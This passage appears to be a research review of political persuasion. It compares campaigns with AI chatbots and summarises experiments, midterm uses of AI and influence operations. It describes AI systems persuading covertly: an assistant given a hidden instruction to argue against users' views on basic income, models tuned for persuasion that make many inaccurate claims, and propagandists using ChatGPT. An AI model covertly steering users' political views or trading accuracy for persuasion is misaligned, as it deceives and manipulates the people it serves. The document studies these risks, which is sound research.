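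Fox News had advantages over a campaign advertisement because it was on all day, people chose to watch it, and it didn't stop after six weeks. The effect may also have depended on the viewer, as it did with Russian television in Ukraine. In their survey of 22,592 people, listed in the table in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Ladd found no effect of Fox's arrival on voters as a whole but a shift of 2.6 points among Republicans and independents.

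A single deep canvassing conversation can change attitudes for months. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that conversations of about ten minutes with canvassers in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In later experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, exclusionary attitudes fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. These experiments were about prejudice and policy, so they don't show that deep canvassing would win votes for a candidate.

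Campaigns are also more effective when voters know little and have no party label to guide them. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and in ballot measures, where people vote directly on a proposed law. Information about local officials may have a similar effect. In Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, Facebook advertisements about incumbents' performance gained an estimated 23 votes per 1,000 appearances, according to Allcott and colleagues' comparison of studies. Their own estimates for the American presidential race were below one vote per 1,000. The Mexican figure is very uncertain, but the contrast fits Klapper's expectation that people are easiest to influence when they have no settled opinion.

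### Why the effects are usually small

Most American voters already know which party they prefer, and by the last weeks of a campaign they have usually heard the arguments they care about. Fewer voters than in the past disagree with their own party on an important issue, so a campaign has less to tell them that might change their vote. But it can still find some voters who disagree with their party. Kalla and Broockman describe a mailing that gained about 4 points among voters whom the campaign had first surveyed individually to see whether they were persuadable. This method is limited because most people don't answer such surveys, but an AI chatbot might learn the same things in conversation.

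Effects also fade. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that had measured voters' support soon after an early message and again later. Three had also tested the same kind of message close to the election. The figures show the change in support in percentage points:

| Message and contest | Soon after an early message | Same message, measured later | New message near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
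| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are hard to explain by chance. The television effect disappeared within a week. A campaign that starts early therefore loses its gains before the vote, but people are harder to persuade later. Coppock and colleagues found weaker evidence that timing matters, because advertisements they showed in several different weeks worked about equally well each time. However, the effects were so small that a decline would have been hard to detect.

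Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out. If both sides win over the same number of people, the polls won't move, however persuasive the advertisements are. Critics have long made this objection to the early minimal effects research. Cancellation doesn't explain Kalla and Broockman's results, because a rival campaign can't respond only to the voters randomly assigned to the treatment group. It may explain part of what Allcott and colleagues found, since they removed both parties' advertisements together. Neither experiment shows what would happen if one side had a large advantage for months. Hewitt et al. (2024) cite research on television showing that tiny effects per person can add up to a meaningful one with enough advertising.

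### When a small effect decides an election

Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 5,229 switches would have reversed the result. At Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of one vote changed per 800 people contacted, Trump's campaign would have had to contact another 4.2 million people, more than the number who voted in the state. At one per 175, it would have had to contact about 915,000 more, which a well-funded campaign might manage. The experiments can't show which rate is closer to the truth, so they can't settle whether campaign contact decides close elections.

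Alexander Coppock also says, in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that small effects from television advertising could decide a close race. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that Fox News may have gained George W. Bush around 10,000 votes in Florida in 2000, where he won by 537. Few other political outcomes depend on so few people. An enemy trying to end public support for a war would have to persuade far more than one person in 175.

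Campaigns can also win by getting their own supporters to vote. The canvassers who failed to change votes in North Carolina raised turnout there by nearly 2 percentage points in a separate experiment. Testing advertisements helps too. Hewitt et al. found that experiments can identify which advertisements persuade people, which is otherwise hard to predict. Most of the benefit of testing goes to campaigns that can afford to show the best advertisements to many voters.

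## How persuasive AI is in a conversation

Campaigns change very few votes shortly before a general election, but in online experiments a single chat with an AI often shifts people's views on a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In most of these experiments, an AI openly argues for a position on a set topic with someone who has agreed to take part. They measure how persuasive AI is once somebody is talking to it, but not how many people would start such a conversation.

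### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched them with a human or an AI for a text conversation, without telling them which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

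The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The laypeople were selected as the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

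| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 12.9 points |

No individual debater or layperson did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on which group the person belonged to.

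The debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they moved people only about 1 point more than before, a difference that could have been due to chance.

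The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters.

The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller outside text. A person can read 294 words far faster than anyone can say them, so a voice assistant might lose much of that advantage. The website also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. The canvassers were strangers to everyone they wrote to, and a trusted friend might be more persuasive.

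### Whether information explains the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could supply more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants who talked to the slower AI also rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them were also lower, but by only about half as much.

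The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' total by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies they made only 4 or 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its replies and the number of its claims, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed, length and number of claims. Long, rapid replies may leave people less time to think of objections.

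*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the information account. The researchers told models either to argue with facts and evidence or simply to persuade. The factual instruction made no difference on average, though it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. Conversations that urged people to act, such as by calling a representative, were more persuasive, but this may be because an AI makes such suggestions mainly to users who already seem to agree.

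This result casts more doubt on whether the instruction helps than on whether information does. The newer models wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation and may have included many facts without being asked. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was on a five-point scale instead of counting claims, so their measure could miss differences in quantity. Information probably helps, but the evidence that it explains most of AI's advantage is weaker than the 89 percent figure suggests.

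### Training, prompting and accuracy

Much of the information account comes from an earlier and larger study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
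| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different training | 3.5 points |
| A second model that chose the most promising reply, used with open-source models | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

The second method used a model trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the reply predicted to be most persuasive was chosen from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need the largest models, and safeguards at the leading companies would not stop everyone.

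Giving the models personal details, such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion, made them only slightly more persuasive. This is surprising given how much Schroeder and colleagues expect from tailored messages. Earlier experiments had also found little benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, detected no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals. However, even a model given no personal details can respond to what a user says in the chat, and this may provide most of the benefit of tailoring.

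Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction, so the gain may depend on the model or on how the conversation works.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. They also estimated that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

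The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects that models run out of accurate things to say.

Participants rarely noticed the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. These results are hard to reconcile with Mercier's theory of open vigilance, which holds that people check claims against what they know. Few people know much about the details of a policy, though, and someone in the middle of a paid chat has little reason to look them up.

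### Policies, candidates and advertisements

It is harder to change people's opinions of a famous politician than of a policy. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. Waldron (2026) reports the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Among more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where the samples were smaller, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

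The same researchers tested a ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that this effect also reached double digits. The contrast within the United States fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that canvassers did better in ballot measures than in contests between parties. AI seems more persuasive than a canvasser or an advertisement, but it still seems to have the least effect where voters have already made up their minds.

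Facts mattered here too, since chatbots became much less persuasive when they could not use them. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

Some of these results can go on the same 100-point scale. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that campaign advertisements moved opinions of candidates by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That scale spans 4 points, so the effect is equivalent to 1.25 points on the 100-point scale.

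| What people saw or did | Average change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Watched advertisements about presidential candidates, 2016 | 1.25 |
| Chatted with an AI for the presidential candidate they opposed, US | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| Read a short AI-written message about a British policy | About 7 |
| Chatted with an AI for a candidate they opposed, Canada and Poland | About 10 |
| Chatted with an AI about a British policy, 2026 experiments | About 12.9 |

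The rows differ in their questions and participants, so small gaps between them mean little. Two rows include only people who opposed the candidate, who could therefore shift further towards the candidate.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared AI directly with human-made campaign material. They counted how many people supported a position afterwards, so their results don't fit on the same scale. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video of a human advocate by 13.5. AI also had a larger effect when arguing against a higher minimum wage, 13.6 points compared with 5.9. A technical fault had left the minimum-wage video blank, so the second comparison relies on an adjusted figure from their earlier study.

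The immigration video lasted at most a minute but had two-thirds of the effect of a conversation that typically took seven turns. A campaign that could show the video to a million people, but get only a few thousand to chat, would gain far more from the video.

### Why the average of earlier studies was close to zero

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. AI was about as persuasive as people, which doesn't mean that it failed to persuade.

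Their search ended in May 2025, before the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7. In seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of having a conversation, so the AI had no chance to answer objections or to produce information faster than its rival could type.

The results varied widely, so the average doesn't reflect real differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues found that conversations favoured AI more than single messages did, after adjusting for the model and the subject. But they estimated several effects from only 12 results, and the same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. The difference between old and new experiments is better evidence, although no experiment has compared all the old and new models under the same conditions.

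### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion matters less if they then do nothing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and farm animals. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate site. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

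Attitude change did not predict behaviour change. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The approaches that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With so few approaches to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. The correlations also compare approaches rather than people, so an individual's opinions could still affect whether she signs.

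Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing increased mostly among those who already had. The AI was therefore converting opponents and, separately, mobilising supporters. The mobilising resembles what the BBC did for Italian partisans, though people risked far less by signing a petition.

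AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The canvassers had to work by text instead of face to face, and people may give away a small windfall more readily than their own savings.

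The wartime films Hovland studied taught soldiers facts but didn't make them much more willing to fight. The AI experiments show that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, but only for actions that take a few minutes and carry almost no risk. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to desert an army, and the petition results are a poor guide to whether it could.

### What the laboratory leaves out

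All of these studies recruited people online, and most paid them to take part. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people who have started talking to an AI about politics may be willing to continue. But these participants had volunteered for a study, and people who would never sign up for one might respond differently.

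Participants may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a particular concern in the *Nature* study because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Demand effects cast more doubt on the size of AI's effect than on its lead over humans, since participants who talked to a human debater had the same reason to be polite. The petitions also ease the concern, because giving a real name and email address takes more commitment than ticking a box.

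The follow-ups also partly test whether people's views really changed. A month after the 2025 conversations, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, and about a third remained in the *Nature* study. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after they had talked about a policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Politeness alone is unlikely to last ten months, so some of the change was real. But the follow-up can't show how much of the other 11 points was genuine persuasion that faded. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later.

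Regular conversations with an AI might renew its persuasive effect, or people might grow tired of it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at influencing people's quiz answers, but its advantage weakened over repeated interactions. A quiz is a limited test because people can learn from a few wrong answers that their adviser is unreliable, and voters seldom get such quick feedback on a political argument.

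Finally, nobody argued for the other side. In an election, a voter who had talked to one party's chatbot would also see opponents' advertisements, hear from friends, and perhaps ask another chatbot whether the claims were true. The effects of two equally persuasive chatbots might cancel out, or the one the voter used last might have the advantage.

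## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how persuasive an AI is when people choose what to talk to it about. They built an AI assistant, gave it a hidden instruction to argue about one policy, and let people use it for everyday purposes in the months before the American midterm elections.

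### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The policy was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally when someone asks about jobs, money or automation.

The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The AI assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. For the first four weeks it had no instructions about basic income. They paid people to use it for tasks such as planning a trip, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

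In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For one group of 1,422, the assistant began arguing against the view of basic income each user had stated beforehand. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when basic income was relevant to the conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. All users earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

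Eight weeks later, 81 percent of participants answered three questions about basic income. One of the groups with the ordinary assistant then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Then they all answered the questions again.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
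| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The stealth effect was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. It would have been borderline on a two-sided test. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

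The last row treats the $1,500 payment as a ballot measure and counts neutral answers as votes against. Its interval is wide, so stealth persuasion may have changed anywhere from no votes to almost 4 in 100. The higher figure would be far more than canvassers usually achieve shortly before a general election.

### Why so little got through

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had seen a mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that figure without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

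Some of the mentions were hardly arguments, because the assistant often acknowledged the benefits of basic income before criticising it. Only 44 percent of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side, and the group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person. The relevant sentences totalled about 54 words in a typical conversation, so the average participant read roughly 65 words of argument in two months, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

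Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the two effects. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received an argument because of the group they were in. That is twice the average for the whole group but only about a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately, whereas a stealth argument could be weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations had included an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although these people were not a random subset. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded at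 the same rate, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, or four times the stealth effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

The researchers also suggest that brief asides don't persuade people, but their test of this is weak. They compared participants by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations had offered. The top third received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's views shifted no more. If each conversation had the average effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which a study of this size could easily miss.

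A smaller test during the first four weeks shows that a hidden instruction can work when the subject does come up. The researchers paid users to discuss social media and mental health with the assistant, which told some of them that social media was good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), about half as much as the overt conversation on basic income. The effect was 0.101 three weeks later and about 0.03 after nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and at least a third of participants missed each of the follow-up surveys before the last. Even so, the result suggests that the main obstacle to stealth persuasion is finding conversations where the subject comes up.

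### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to produce persuasion that is both effective and undetected. Even their restrained "stealth" assistant attracted some suspicion. Its users rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than users of the ordinary assistant rated theirs. They also saw it as more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

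It is less clear that a company would lose customers this way. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid them to use it, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary users would have left. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

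Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The payments encouraged people to chat more, and basic income was easier to bring up than most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent, so an assistant with a hidden instruction about abortion would rarely get a chance to follow it.

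The war in Iran came up in 0.7 percent of conversations, but these users were in the United States. People under bombardment would presumably ask about the war much more often, which would give an assistant more chances to influence them. Nobody has run such an experiment in a country at war.

A determined company could also go further than Velez and colleagues, who removed paragraphs that brought up basic income awkwardly and did not train the model to be more persuasive. It could slant answers on many subjects at once, though outsiders who regularly checked its answers would then have more chances to notice.

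The assistant was cautious because the researchers were imitating a company that wants to avoid detection. A government that had banned rival assistants would have less reason to worry about annoying users. The experiment is therefore good evidence about discreet persuasion by a company with competitors, but weak evidence about persuasion by a state monopoly. It also lasted only eight weeks, while people may use the same assistant for years.

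### How often people ask about politics

If a user raises politics, an assistant has an opportunity to persuade without introducing the subject itself. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Of these, 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues broadly, about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

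Other figures are similar or somewhat higher. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler classified between 5 and 18 percent of queries in collections from Grok and ChatGPT as political. Most of these were requests for facts, such as the date of an election. A Pew survey found that 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

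Many more people see AI-written answers when they use a search engine. In a survey by an American political consultants' foundation, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary, but only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reports the survey in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

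These summaries avoid part of the exposure problem because people don't have to start a conversation with an AI to see them. They are short, so the experiments on long conversations can't show how persuasive the summaries are. They can do harm without persuading anyone, since a wrong polling date could make someone miss the vote. Bode and Groome report that the researcher Kevin Greene found most answers about how, when and where to vote to be accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

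### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns tried to start conversations themselves by text message. Usually a person wrote the first text and an AI took over if the voter replied, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One vendor, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and with about 50 by July 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI texting although he called himself "personally pretty against AI". He saw it as another way to make voters feel heard.

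Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 100 texts. It said 5 to 10 percent of people replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchanged ten or more texts. At those rates, 50 to 200 of every 10,000 people contacted would exchange ten or more texts. That is more than the 17 to 34 Tadepalli calculated for one campaign, but a vendor has reason to give favourable figures.

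If each long exchange were as persuasive as the overt conversation about basic income, which moved support by 21 percentage points, the campaign would change between 10 and 42 votes for every 10,000 people it texted. That many votes could decide a very close ballot measure. But the estimate assumes that the effect lasts until election day, and it is probably too high for a contest between well-known candidates. The vendors described how many people replied and how long they stayed in the conversation, but did not report any measured effect on votes.

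Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. Xinhua reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project thought the new figure was almost certainly too low, because AI-made material is hard to detect. These figures measure output and spending, and don't show whether the advertisements won more votes than ones made without AI would have.

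On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

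The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that this gave the claim more authority and helped it reach a much broader audience. But the article doesn't report how many people asked or any effect on votes, and anyone who asked whether Talarico had been accused may already have heard the rumour.

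Chatbots did better with older falsehoods than with new accusations, which are harder to handle because nobody has yet published a rebuttal. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group. Most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

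### Influence operations

AI companies can see how some propagandists use their products, and OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned. The table draws on three OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). It also draws on an October 2026 report covered in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

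| Operation | Output | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked, October 2025 | Comments on several platforms | Little or no engagement, often only from the network's own accounts |
| China-linked, June 2026 | Comments and images about data centres, tariffs and other subjects | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Russian, August 2026 | A fake think tank and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" | Relatively small audiences |
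| Russian, October 2026 | Hoaxes and a fake research centre in Latin America | At least one school event and a response from a European politician |
| Iranian, October 2026 | Almost 100 articles by seven invented authors | Publication by real outlets, with unknown readership |

OpenAI uses a six-level "breakout scale", on which level 1 means that activity stayed on one platform and level 2 means that it appeared on several but attracted little attention. Even a high score would not show that an operation had changed anyone's mind. None of these reports includes a measured effect on public opinion.

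GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, said in June 2025 that the covert operations in the company's report that month had not generally gained more engagement by using AI. He added that OpenAI had stopped most of them early, so their small audiences don't show how far they might have spread otherwise.

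The company also notes that Chinese strategy favours models running on the operators' own computers, where no American company can observe them. OpenAI has a financial interest in the subject, since CyberScoop points out that it is raising money for data centres and was reporting on propaganda against them. However, its report did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to data centres.

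Governments have documented some of the same groups. In May 2025 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, attributed 77 operations conducted between August 2023 and March 2025 to Storm-1516, a figure that also measures output rather than effect.

The operation that OpenAI considered the widest-reaching it had found so far owed little to AI. Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

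The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had not caused. Local employees did much of the work of their fake research centre, apparently without knowing who they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This fits the results of the field experiment and the text messages, where finding an audience was a major obstacle.

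### Fakes aimed at people at war

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, and it spread on social media. The fake was crude, and the Ukrainian government had warned people to expect one. Zelensky dismissed it the same day in a video of his own.

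No survey seems to have measured how the fake video affected Ukrainian morale. Bartusevičius and colleagues surveyed Ukrainians that spring, but they were not testing the effect of a video. Ukrainian forces kept fighting, so the fake did not cause a general surrender, though it may have confused some people for a few hours.

Better fakes circulated during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, including AI-made footage of destruction in Israel that had not happened. The BBC's verification team found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them across several platforms. That total doesn't show how many Israelis watched the videos, believed them, or became less willing to support the war. Many viewers may have been Iran's sympathisers abroad who enjoyed seeing apparent evidence of its success.

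A network of more than 50 fake accounts on X tried to turn Iranians against their government during the same war. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the network posted a probably AI-generated video of an attack on Evin prison in Tehran on the day Israel bombed it, and urged people to free the prisoners. Citizen Lab thought an Israeli government agency or contractor was the most likely operator.

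This case resembles the wartime combination of Allied bombs and BBC broadcasts more closely than election campaigns do, because the message accompanied a real attack. Citizen Lab found limited engagement from real users, although some posts had tens of thousands of views, and no uprising followed. The posts may still have changed what Iranians thought of their government, since people who agreed with them had good reason to keep quiet.

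The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 was mainly about the war with the United States, and produced material in Persian and English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which he thought would have been much harder a few years earlier. But some of the outlets were easy to get into. One was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without staff review. Nobody has reported how many people read the articles or whether they weakened American support for the war.

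## Where the historical record may not carry over to AI

Most propagandists in the historical record sent the same message to everyone they could reach and learned little about how people took it. An AI assistant can answer each person separately, and the company that runs it can see every answer, so some lessons from the record may not apply to AI. But an AI company has no bombers or secret police, and its customers can switch to a rival, so the record could also lead readers to overestimate AI's power to persuade.

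### Conversations by the million

The estimate that campaigns change only about one vote in 800 shortly before a general election may not apply to AI, which can hold millions of conversations at once and draw on more facts than any canvasser. AI can also answer objections, but so can canvassers, and the estimate includes their doorstep conversations.

The facts may matter more than the amount of text. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. The effect fell sharply when the AI could not use evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Telling it to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 but did not detectably reduce the effect. But the evidence was on the AI's side, which is an unusual advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and about 50 words a reply in arguments over policy, its effect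 fell by nearly a third.

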